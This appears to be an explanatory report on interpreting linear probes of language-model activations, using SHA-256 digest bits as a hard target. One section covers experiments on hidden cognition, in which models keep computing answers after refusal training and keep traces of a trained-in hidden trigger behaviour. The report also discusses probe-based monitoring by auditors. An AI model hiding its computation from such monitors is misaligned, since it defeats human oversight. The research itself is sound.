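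The earlier bound on gradients, which shrinks as the number of possible targets grows, helps explain the difference. It was about G/32,768 for an unknown parity of 30 bits. Those bits form only 435 pairs, so for a two-bit parity the bound allows a signal of up to G/21. The proof also uses a network whose feed-forward layer is fixed in advance to turn the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which two positions to combine.

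We can do the same calculation for a step of SHA-256. Each bit of Σ₀(a) is the XOR of three register bits. If a learner doesn't know which three of the 256 bits to use, there are about 2.8 million possible combinations, and the bound allows a signal of up to G/1,660. About 2.8 million examples would reduce the sampling noise to that level, and a laptop can produce them in seconds. Ch and Maj should be even easier to learn because they correlate strongly with single input bits. The calculation suggests that the known obstacle doesn't apply to a single step, but it doesn't prove that a network trained on all the steps would succeed.

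*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that, in theory, even a very simple predictor can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable dataset of worked steps. The predictor computes a weighted sum of the previous tokens for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest sum. It can't compute the XOR of x and y directly, but if it first writes down x AND y, it can compute x XOR y as the weighted sum x + y − 2·(x AND y). The result holds because any efficient program breaks down into steps of this kind.

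This requires someone to supply the steps. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity. A more expressive predictor can use fewer tokens, but each step is then harder to learn.

In Malach's analysis, the number of examples needed grows with the number of steps, because the learner may need a different rule for each step. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, assumed instead that the same rule produces every token. This is closer to how a language model works, since the model uses the same weights at every step. Each worked example of T steps then provides T examples of the same rule, and the number of worked examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of T.

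Joshi and colleagues also proved that hiding the steps can make an easy problem infeasible. In their example, each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. If the learner sees every bit of the chain, each one gives a linear inequality for the unknown weights, and standard methods solve such systems efficiently. A long enough chain can simulate any constant-depth threshold circuit, so if those circuits are hard to learn, no efficient learner succeeds when it sees only the last bit. They are hard to learn if factoring is hard. About d² examples contain enough information even without the steps, but finding the weights takes too much computation, as with keyed hash functions.

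Some analyses score a learner only on its final answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts one wrong token anywhere in the chain as a failure. The choice of measure would hardly matter for a hash, since almost any error in an intermediate step changes the digest.

With intermediate supervision, the training data would contain the output of every operation in SHA-256. Preparing the data would require the algorithm, so the network would be learning to copy a known procedure. This doesn't contradict the results on learning hash functions from examples.

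### Multiplication without written steps

A network that learns from written steps may still need to write them after training, but experiments on multiplication show that training can move the steps inside the network. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers, using 80,800 examples. Some networks saw only the problems and answers. Others first saw the working too, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. The researchers then deleted eight tokens of the working after each pass through the data, until only the problem and answer remained.

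| Training | Layers | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | 2 | under 1% |
| Problems and answers only | 12 | under 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Running sums as an extra target | 2 | 99% |

The networks trained only on answers got about 80 per cent of digits right. They learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, and later the third-lowest, but never the four in between, which depend on many products of digits at once. Training stalled even though partial success is rewarded in multiplication, unlike in hashing.

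The last row of the table comes from a network that never saw written steps. Bai and colleagues gave it an extra target at each digit, the column's total including any carry from the previous column. For 12 × 34, the totals from right to left are 8, 10 and 4. The 10 leaves a 0 and its carried 1 is already counted in the 4, so the answer is 408. Learning to predict these totals was enough for the network to learn the whole task. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) uses the same method for binary addition, with the carries as targets during training only.

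After training, the successful networks wrote only the answer. Bai and colleagues examined the one whose training had begun with written steps. Its first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at earlier positions, and its second layer collects the products required for each digit of the answer. A linear probe could read the column totals from its activations far more accurately than from those of the network trained on answers alone. The two networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same multiplication problems, and differed only in whether the training included the steps.

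It is less certain that plain training must fail. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier model with two billion parameters that reached 95 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single line. If the products of digits form a two-dimensional grid and a network repeatedly applies one local rule to it, 321 parameters are enough. But the grid builds part of the multiplication algorithm into the network, so the designer supplies the missing knowledge through the architecture instead of the training targets.

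If the same method worked for a hash, the network would compute digests without writing out the intermediate steps. The number of layers would limit how many steps it could do internally, because the rounds of a hash have to run one after another. A two-layer network could learn four-digit multiplication because most of the products can be computed in parallel.

### Language models that run the algorithm in text

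A model with too few layers can instead write down each intermediate result as text and read it back. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that this works for any program on a standard model of a computer. Their transformer writes every change to memory as an address and a value, and reads from memory by attending to the most recent entry with the right address. The number of layers stays fixed, but the width has to grow slowly with the length of the run. SHA-256 can be built entirely from additions, shifts, ANDs, ORs and XORs, each of which takes a number of tokens proportional to the word size.

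*The mining process*, an article about how Bitcoin uses SHA-256, describes the algorithm as simple enough to compute by hand. The computation is long, though. A model that writes eight intermediate words per round (Σ₁, Ch, T₁, Σ₀, Maj, T₂ and the new a and e) and three for each of the 48 computed words of the message schedule must produce 656 words, or 5,248 hexadecimal digits. One wrong digit almost always makes the digest wrong. If errors were independent, the model could make only about one error per 50,000 digits to get 90% of digests right.

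There seem to be no published measurements, even from 2026, of how often language models complete SHA-256 this way without tools. The closest evidence comes from simpler repetitive tasks. In *How Focused Are LLMs?*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models without tools on tasks such as adding long numbers or replacing every letter in a string with the next one. An output counted as correct only if every character was right.

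With independent errors, the share of perfect outputs would fall gradually as e^(−βN), where N is the length and β the error rate. Instead the models were almost perfect on short outputs and then failed abruptly, typically somewhere between 10 and 100 characters. Hou and colleagues fitted the results with an error rate that itself grows with length:

```
share of perfect outputs = exp(−β₀ · α^(N−1) · N)
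```

With β₀ = 0.0001 and α = 1.1, for example, the formula gives 99 per cent perfect outputs at a length of 20, 59 per cent at 50, and practically none at 100. If errors were independent (α = 1), it would still give 99 per cent at 100. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors and noise spread between tokens through attention, but their evidence is mainly that a simple statistical model of such interactions produces the same curve.

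These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably stay accurate for longer. The formula also implies that splitting a long task into separate prompts should help, because each part starts again with a low error rate. SHA-256 splits easily into rounds, but the eight intermediate words of one round contain 64 hexadecimal digits, which is already in the range where the 2025 models began to fail on much simpler operations.

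## What does it show when a probe fails to find a hash-derived property?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model computes SHA-256 digests internally. The researcher generates 20,000 random strings of 20 lowercase letters and labels each with the first bit of its digest. The model has 40 layers and reads one string at a time. At each layer, the researcher records the activations at the string's last token, trains a linear probe on half of the strings and tests it on the other half. All 40 probes score between 48.9 and 51.1 per cent, about the range expected from random guessing across 40 probes.

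The strings have to be random because a model may have memorised the digests of common words such as "hello" from web pages. There are about 2 × 10^28 strings of 20 letters, so the model has almost certainly never seen any of the random strings used in the test.

It is tempting to conclude that the activations contain no information about the bit. In fact, they almost certainly determine it.

### The activations contain the whole bit

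Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information. For a label Y and activations Z, it is

```
I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)
```

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A balanced label has H(Y) = 1. If the activations determine the string, they also determine its digest, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is a full bit. This definition sets no limit on how much computation it takes to get from the activations to the label.

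Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this argument to BERT, an early transformer. They assumed that BERT never produces the same activations for two different inputs. Processing a sentence can't add information about its linguistic properties, and under this assumption it can't remove any either. So a researcher knows before training a probe that the activations contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does.

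Five years later, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of the assumption for the transformers behind current language models. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights fall in with probability 0. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different final activations. Random starting weights therefore do so with probability 1, and the proof shows that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

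Experimental results are consistent with this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations at the last token. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of activations was 0.62 apart, far above the threshold of one millionth for counting them as identical.

They also recovered prompts from activations. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the activations there, then does the same for each later token. It exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, including ten random token sequences, in an average of 28 seconds each. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered 97.5 per cent of ten-token prompts from the same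 model with a slower search that commits to each token only once.

Anyone with the model's weights could therefore recover the string from the activations and run SHA-256 on it to get the hash bit with perfect accuracy. This would work equally well on a model with random weights, because that person, not the model, would be computing the hash.

One of the proof's two relevant limits is the position of the probe. Only the last token's activations can depend on the whole prompt, as von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. Halfway through a 20-letter string, 141 trillion endings are still possible, and about half of them lead to a digest whose first bit is 1, so no probe at that point could predict that bit measurably better than chance.

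The other limit is that the proof treats activations as exact real numbers. Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. Some very long prompts must collide even at ordinary precision. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2^65,536 possible values, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts than that once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens. A random 20-letter string carries only 94 bits, so a list of that size can easily hold it.

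The same reasoning applies to the model's output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the next-token probabilities also determine the prompt. In principle, then, every language model's output probabilities contain enough information to compute the first digest bit of whatever short text it has just read.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right for the hash experiment, but it doesn't show what the model computes, because the mutual information is one bit whether or not the model computes the digest, and it was already one bit before training.

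H(Y) minus a probe's average error in bits is only a lower bound on mutual information. A probe that answers "50 per cent" for every string has an error of one bit, so the bound is 0, while the true value is 1. Smaller gaps occur with ordinary properties. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that 0.36 bits of uncertainty remain about a Turkish word's part of speech given BERT's activations, and 0.23 bits given fastText vectors, which ignore the word's context. They assume that BERT's activations determine the word, so the activations can't contain less information than the fastText vectors. They attribute such reversals to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

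### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure of information that accounts for the reader's computational limits. In the paper's example, intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are of no use to someone who can't decrypt them.

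The definition starts with a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes the activations z and gives a probability to each possible label y:

```
H_V(Y | Z)  = lowest average of −log₂ f(y | z) over all f in V
I_V(Z → Y)  = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)
```

H_V(Y) is the lowest average error that predictors in V can reach without using the activations. If V contains every function, the usable information I_V equals the mutual information. For linear probes on the hash bit, the lowest average error appears to be about one bit, so the usable information is about zero.

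Suppose the model did compute the bit and wrote it into one of its activations. The mutual information would still be one bit, but the usable information for a linear probe would rise from about zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues emphasise that computation can create usable information but not mutual information. We can learn about computation from a probe only because of this difference.

The definition is a problem for hashes because it uses the best predictor in V, whether or not training could find it. If V includes networks deep enough to recover the string and hash it, the usable information is one bit, even though no practical amount of training on labelled examples would produce such a network.

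In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure how much of some data looks random to programs with limited running time. Among all programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. That average is the time-bounded entropy. For a pseudorandom generator that stretches a short seed to n bits, they proved that the time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε, where ε is the negligible advantage of the best efficient test. The ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed.

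In the hash experiment, a random key placed before each string can serve as the seed. Given the strings, a 256-bit key determines all 20,000 labels, so the labels' ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits. If keyed SHA-256 is pseudorandom, the labels still look like nearly 20,000 bits of noise to an efficient reader chosen before the key was drawn. If the experiment uses no key, the measure doesn't help, because the public SHA-256 program is itself a short description of the labels.

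### What the model might be doing

Several kinds of model would give the same 40 scores. The table shows, in bits, how much information about the bit each of three kinds of reader can use at the layer and position the researcher probed. It assumes the signal is clear wherever the model stores the bit.

| The model | Linear probe | Probe with a small hidden layer | Unlimited reader |
|---|---|---|---|
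| does not compute the bit | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |
| stores it along one direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stores it as the XOR of two directions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| stores it only at another layer or a later position | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |

**If the model does not compute the bit**, every probe that has to learn from examples correctly fails to find it. Belinkov describes comparing a probe with a separate classifier trained on the inputs themselves, which serves as an upper bound. For most properties of language this bound is high, and a probe that scores far below it suggests that the model has discarded information or made it hard to extract. For a hash bit, a classifier trained on the raw strings also scores 50 per cent, so a failed probe does not suggest that the model has done either.

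**The model stores the bit along one direction.** This means that some weighted sum of the activations is high when the bit is 1 and low when it is 0. A linear probe can read such a bit, but it may still miss it if the signal is weak and the training set is small. As a simple model, let the activations be d independent noise values with standard deviation 1, and let the bit shift them by m in one direction or its opposite. A probe that takes the difference between the two classes' average activations as its weights has an expected accuracy of about

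```
Φ( m² / √(m² + d/n) )
```

after n training examples, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With d = 4,096 and n = 10,000, a strong signal of m = 3 gives 99.8 per cent. With m = 0.1, the best possible weights would score 54.0 per cent, but the trained probe scores only 50.6, which a test on 10,000 strings can't reliably distinguish from guessing. With a million training examples it would reach 53.4.

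**The model stores the bit as the XOR of two directions.** Each direction holds a balanced bit that is unrelated to the label by itself, and the label is 1 when the two bits differ. The activations form four clusters at the corners of a square, with equal labels at opposite corners. A straight line can put three of the four corners on the correct side, which gives 75 per cent accuracy. As with parity, ordinary training leaves both weights near zero instead of finding that line. If the model has thousands of other dimensions, noise in them then determines the probe's answers, and it scores about 50 per cent. A probe with a hidden layer can read the bit easily.

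Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move records from the board game Othello, is a real example. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers first found no simple linear encoding of the board, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. The linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled each disc as black or white, whereas the network represents whether it belongs to the player about to move. Colour is the XOR of ownership and whose turn it is, so linear probes worked once the researchers changed the labels to ownership.

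When language models reason at length, they can also encode information in ways that a linear probe cannot fully read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer correctly. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, linear probes scored 0.64 and probes with hidden layers scored 0.76. Without extended reasoning, the hidden layers made little or no difference.

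**The model stores the bit at another layer or position.** A model may compute a value in the middle layers, use it and then overwrite it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the truth of a statement is easiest to read from the middle layers of small models. A linear classifier with some preprocessing reached 94 per cent at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, but in later layers the information is gone or no longer linearly separable.

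The hash researcher probed every layer but only one position. A model might start hashing only at the token after the string, once it is clear that the string has ended. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* probes several positions after the instruction at every layer, which covers this possibility. But a wider search requires a stricter threshold, because some probes will score above 50 per cent by chance. Searching 40 layers and 20 positions takes 800 probes, and if all of them were guessing at random, the best would typically score about 51.6 per cent on 10,000 strings.

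**The model has computed the bit but stores it in a form that no feasible computation can decode.** In that case, every practical probe fails at every layer and position.

### How much a failed probe should change an estimate

How strongly a failure counts against the claim that the model computes the bit depends on probe sensitivity, the probability that the probe succeeds when the model does compute it. Let p be the probability that the researcher gave to the claim beforehand and s the sensitivity. If the probe never succeeds on a model that doesn't compute the bit, Bayes' rule gives

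```
P(computes | probe fails) = p(1 − s) / ( p(1 − s) + 1 − p )
```

With p = 10 per cent and s = 0.9, the numerator is 0.01 and the denominator is 0.91, so the probability falls to 1.1 per cent. With s = 0.1, it falls only to 9.1 per cent.

| Probe sensitivity | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 47.4% |

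A failure multiplies the odds that the model computes the bit by 1 − s. Occasional false positives hardly change this. If the probe also succeeded on 5 per cent of models that don't compute the bit, the 1.1 per cent would rise to 1.2 per cent.

Sensitivity is the detection rate averaged over the ways the model might store the bit, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the researcher thinks a model that computes the bit would store it along one direction with probability 50 per cent, as an XOR with probability 25 per cent, and at an unprobed position with probability 25 per cent. The linear probes detect 95 per cent of the single-direction cases and none of the others. Their sensitivity is then 0.475, and their failure lowers the estimate from 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent. If the researcher adds probes with hidden layers, covers the missing positions and can detect 90 per cent of the other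 cases, the sensitivity rises to 0.925. Failure of the whole set then lowers the estimate from 10 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

Repeating the same kind of probe adds much less evidence than running independent tests. Forty linear probes, for example, would all miss a bit stored as an XOR in every layer. The sensitivity of a set of probes cannot exceed the probability that the model stores the bit in a form that at least one of them can read.

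### Measuring sensitivity on models that contain the bit

A researcher doesn't have to guess how well a probe detects a given form of storage. Hashes make it easy to build test models, because an ordinary program can supply the right value of the bit for any string:

1. Take a copy of the language model, compute each string's digest outside it, and add a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen layer whenever the first bit is 1. The rest of the model then runs as usual. Hand-set weights that compute the hash are a more realistic but more laborious alternative.
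2. Make many such models that differ in the layer, the position, the strength of the signal and the form of storage.
3. Train the probes on each model with the same settings and the same number of strings as in the real experiment.
4. Count the share of models in which at least one probe passes a threshold fixed in advance.

On 10,000 test strings, a threshold of 52 per cent accuracy is four standard errors above chance. If 40 guessers took the test, at least one would pass in only about one in 800 experiments, so it is reasonable to assume there are no false positives.

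If the probes succeed on 18 of 20 such models, their estimated sensitivity is 0.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.99. A failure on the real model would then lower a prior probability of 10 per cent to between about 0.1 and 3.4 per cent. Testing more models narrows this range, but the estimate applies only to the forms of storage that the researcher included. If all twenty models store the bit along a single direction, for example, the result doesn't show how well the probes find bits stored in other ways.

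The test models should also resemble the real one. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used linear probes to recover each number in a short sequence from the final state of small recurrent networks. The probes were almost perfect on the simplest type of network, but less accurate at some positions in the more complex GRUs and LSTMs. Sensitivity measured on one architecture may therefore overstate a probe's sensitivity on another.

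Low sensitivity is a practical concern when probing real language models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 12 tasks on six models using function vectors, which are patterns added to a model's activations to make it carry out a task, such as naming an object's colour. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector made the model perform the task although the logit lens, which converts activations directly into next-token scores, couldn't read the answer from intermediate layers. Probes with a hidden layer succeeded in five of these. In some combinations, no decoder recovered the answer, even though steering succeeded 46 to 90 per cent of the time. Some of these failures may be correct, because a model can give an answer when steered without having computed it at the probed layers, whereas researchers who plant a hash bit in a model know that it is there.

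### Why depth matters more for the full hash

The starting estimate of 10 per cent was only an illustration, and it is far too high for a full SHA-256 digest in a single forward pass. The hand-built network needs 129 hidden layers for one block, and the model in the experiment has only 40. The model would also have to learn the algorithm in training and run it on strings that nobody asked it to hash.

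If these considerations lower the estimate to one in a million, a failed probe with sensitivity 0.9 lowers it to one in ten million, and one with sensitivity 0.1 hardly changes it. The conclusion is the same in both cases, and it comes from the depth of the circuit. This argument also applies however the model might store the bit, including in ways the researcher hasn't thought of. It isn't a proof, because a much shallower circuit might exist, although nobody has found one.

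The probe matters more when the model's depth does not rule out computing the hash. The hand-built design needs only two layers per round, so a 40-layer model could easily fit a four-round version of the hash. A model that first writes out intermediate results as text can also spread the rounds over many forward passes. In these cases, the researcher has to rely on what they know about the model's training and on the measured sensitivity of the probes.

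### When a failed linear probe is good evidence

Many researchers would still take 40 linear probes at chance seriously, and they are right to treat them as evidence that the property isn't directly available to the next layer. Each layer starts by computing weighted sums, so the next layer can immediately use a feature that lies along one direction, and a linear probe tests for such a feature. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, report that many neuroscientists use only linear probes for a similar reason. They want to know what the next brain region could read out, and an unrestricted probe might identify objects from signals in the retina, which doesn't recognise objects itself.

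Ivanova and colleagues add that the assumption can fail because most transformations between layers are non-linear. A layer can use a single ReLU unit, as the hand-built hash network does, to compute the XOR of two stored bits. A linear probe on the layer's input would miss that XOR, but one that also read the units inside the layer could find it. A model can store a bit as an XOR that linear probes miss, but it usually has to convert the bit to a more easily read form to use it.

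The argument is strongest when the bit determines the next token. If a model always writes "1" or "0" according to the first digest bit, the score for "1" minus the score for "0" is positive exactly when the bit is 1. Both scores are weighted sums of the final activations, so a perfect linear probe must exist at the last layer. Such a probe may not exist if the model uses the bit for something else and discards it before the last layer.

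Some experimental evidence also supports relying on linear probes. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested both linear probes and probes with a hidden layer on 19 layers of four audio-language models. Adding the hidden layer changed accuracy by between −4.1 and +0.4 percentage points, with an average of −1.0. The paper concludes that the linear scores are close to the most that anyone could decode at those layers. That seems too strong, because a probe with a hidden layer can closely imitate a linear one. Its lower scores on average suggest that it learned less well from the available data, so it may have missed non-linear signals too. Still, the results suggest that the linear probes missed nothing easy to find.

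Even XORs may be less of a problem than the geometry suggests. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation that models often give the XOR of two features its own direction, which a linear probe can read. In the small network that the paper analyses, the readout weights for the XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for one of the original features. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe would tend to favour the original feature when both fit the training data.

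The failed probes in the hash experiment justify the conclusion that the model probably doesn't store the bit along one direction, with a strong signal, at the positions tested. If the researcher initially gave a 10 per cent chance that it does, and the probes detect 95 per cent of such cases, their failure lowers that chance to 0.6 per cent. An auditor who plans to monitor the model with linear probes would learn that there is currently no plain signal to monitor. Ruling out the computation itself would also require showing that a model that computes the bit would probably store it in this form.

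## What does it show when a probe succeeds on a target that is hard to compute?

If one of the 40 linear probes in the hash experiment had scored 99 per cent on new strings, that success would have been much stronger evidence than 40 failures. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum, while SHA-256 takes 64 rounds that have to run one after another. If such a simple probe gets the bit right on strings it has never seen, the model must have done nearly all of the computation.

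### The argument from hard targets

Olli Järviniemi made this argument on the forum LessWrong while proposing an experiment on hidden computation. The experiment uses the knapsack problem, where each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It has four steps:

1. Train a language model on correct answers until it can solve problems with about ten items.
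2. Train a probe to read the solution from the model's activations.
3. Train the model to refuse to answer such problems.
4. Test whether the probe can still read the solution.

If a probe can recover the target from the model's activations, the refusal training has changed what the model writes but has not removed the computation. This conclusion only follows if the target is too hard for the probe to compute by itself.

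In a more extreme example, the model is given a large number n that is the product of two primes, p and q, with p the smaller, and a linear probe recovers the remainder when p is divided by 3. Järviniemi concludes that the model must be doing much of the computation needed to factor n, even if it never uses that remainder. The remainder of n doesn't determine the remainder of p. Both 55 (5 × 11) and 91 (7 × 13) leave 1 when divided by 3, but their smaller factors, 5 and 7, leave 2 and 1. Nobody has proved that finding this one remainder is as hard as factoring. However, a fast method for finding the remainder when p is divided by any small prime could be used to factor n quickly, because enough such remainders determine p.

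When a probe succeeds, it and the layers below it form a single circuit that computes the target. If every such circuit needs at least 100 layers and the probe has one, the model supplies at least 99. For factoring and hashing, we don't know of such a minimum, only that nobody has found a much shorter circuit.

### What the probe could add

Järviniemi accepts that the probe, rather than the model, may perform the last step. For SHA-256, we can calculate how much this could matter. Suppose a model runs all 64 rounds but not the final addition, and its activations contain the bits of register a. The first digest bit is the top bit of a + 6a09e667, which is 1 when a lies between about 9 and 59 per cent of the way through its range. A probe can compute the value of a as a weighted sum of its bits, but a single threshold can mark only one end of that interval. If the probe answers 1 whenever a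 is below the upper end, it is right 91 per cent of the time.

A score of 91 per cent could therefore come from a model that never finished the digest, though it would still have computed 64 rounds. A linear probe could supply much less of the missing computation if the model had stopped at an earlier round, because the new value of register a includes XORs of three register bits, which no single weighted sum can compute.

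### Correlated shortcuts

Jérémy Scheurer, of the safety lab Apollo Research, objected that the model could be computing something else that correlates with the solution. This is a real problem for knapsack, because a simple rule that takes the items with the most value per unit of weight first finds most of the best set on many small problems. A probe could therefore predict most items correctly from value per unit of weight alone, even though the rule can miss the best set. Take a weight limit of 10, one item with weight 6 and value 9, and two items with weight 5 and value 7 each. The rule picks the first item and has no room left, for a total of 9, while the other two would have given 14. Even a full search is short for ten items, which have only 1,024 possible sets.

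Järviniemi replied that if the problem is hard enough and the probe is accurate, the model must be doing most of the computation, whatever quantity it represents. This is right for targets that are hard on typical inputs. If some quantity agrees with the target on 99 per cent of inputs, then computing it solves 99 per cent of the problems, so it can't be easy to compute. Small knapsack problems aren't hard on typical inputs, but a digest bit seems to be, because nobody knows a quick calculation that agrees with it measurably more often than chance.

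### A related experiment

Nobody seems to have published the knapsack experiment, but Järviniemi ran a related one in July 2024. In *An experiment on hidden cognition*, each prompt to Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained a user profile and a request to explain a topic. The model learned to include the word "surprise" or a variant of it when the profile met a condition defined by a small decision tree. For example, an employed man met the condition if he had a doctorate, and a woman with a premium account met it if her connection was secure.

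| Stage | Accuracy of a linear probe for the condition |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 74% |
| After learning the behaviour | 100%, from layer 13 onwards |
| After training that removed the behaviour | about 90% |
| After 10,000 examples of that training | about 85% |

About 200 examples were enough to remove the behaviour, so traces of the condition lasted much longer than the behaviour did. Järviniemi nevertheless called the experiment quite uninformative, because it isn't clear what 90 per cent accuracy means. The condition is too easy to predict from partial information. A guesser who knew only the user's gender would be right about 65 per cent of the time, and each further field would raise that a little. The probe may have read a leftover computation of the whole condition, or only some of its parts.

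A hash bit of the profile would not have this problem, because knowing part of the computation does not help predict the bit. But the model could not have learned it from examples. Järviniemi tried to train the model on more complicated decision trees and could not reach high accuracy. Harder targets make a successful probe easier to interpret but are also harder to train into a model. Researchers could compromise by using a middle digit of a long product, which small networks can learn when their training includes the intermediate steps.

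In a comment on the post, Järviniemi also describes a brief test with medians. The model was asked for the median of a list such as 23, 15, 33, 30, 25, 21 and 28. Sometimes it was also told that the answer would help a harmful plan, which made it refuse. Probes read the correct answer about equally well in both cases, which suggests that the model still worked out the median when it refused. However, a median is not a very hard target. In this list both the median and the mean are 25, and a linear probe can compute the mean as a weighted sum of the numbers.

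### When a success is probably a mistake

A probe can also succeed without the model computing the hash. Using random strings rules out digests the model has memorised, but the same string may still appear in both the training and test sets, or the program that prepares the prompts may accidentally include the digest.

Such errors matter most when the claim is unlikely to begin with. Suppose the chance that a 40-layer model computes a full SHA-256 digest in one forward pass is one in a million, and one experiment in a thousand has a leak that lets a probe succeed. Then even if the probes never miss a real computation, a success raises the probability only to about one in a thousand, so the researcher should look for a leak. If the target were a four-round hash with a starting probability of 10 per cent, a success at the same leak rate would raise the probability to 99 per cent.

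Comparing probes across layers can help show whether the model computed the target or the label leaked. A model needs several layers to compute a hard target, so probes should fail in the early layers and succeed only later. If a probe already succeeds at the first layer, where the activations contain little more than the current token, the label has probably leaked.

### Readable does not mean used

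A model may compute a value without using it, like the network with the unused parity unit. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example in which the unused value looks like a natural step towards the answer. A network receives three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units:

```
unit 1 = i + j
unit 2 = i + j + k
unit 3 = k
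output = 0·(unit 1) + 1·(unit 2) + 0·(unit 3)
```

A probe can read i + j perfectly from unit 1, but the output does not depend on that unit. The probe's success therefore does not show that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, the units are 3, 6 and 3. If we replace the value of unit 1 with 9, its value for the digits 4, 5 and 6, the output is still 6. If the network used i + j, the output would change to 12.

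Trained networks also carry information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set had only past-tense main verbs, so tense could not help with the task, while in the other the tense varied. The researchers then trained probes to predict tense from the networks' sentence representations.

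| Network | Tense varied in training | Tense always past |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent network | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Recurrent network, random initial word vectors | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Chance accuracy is 50 per cent, so the probes read tense well from networks whose task did not require it. Most of the information about tense came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. When the vectors started out random, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent but remained almost the same in both versions.

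In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to classify whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings, as noise. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on smaller networks, which have less room for irrelevant information.

These results are a reason not to infer from a successful probe that a network uses the information, but they don't weaken the argument from hard targets. Tense and the letter c are easy to read from the input, so a network can keep them just by passing the input along. It can't get a digest bit this way because it has to compute the bit first. Training is also unlikely to produce a long computation that never affects the output, although one may remain after training removes the behaviour that used it.

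A probe's success on a hard target needs explaining, so it is more meaningful than a failure, which anyone would expect. The reverse is true of easy properties such as tense, and there the remark by Ravichander and colleagues holds that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe on digest bits should fail, so researchers can use these bits as a negative control. This extends an idea that Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed for probes of language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They wanted to know whether a probe reads a property from the activations or learns the task itself.

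Their main example is predicting each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "love" might always be a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

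| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
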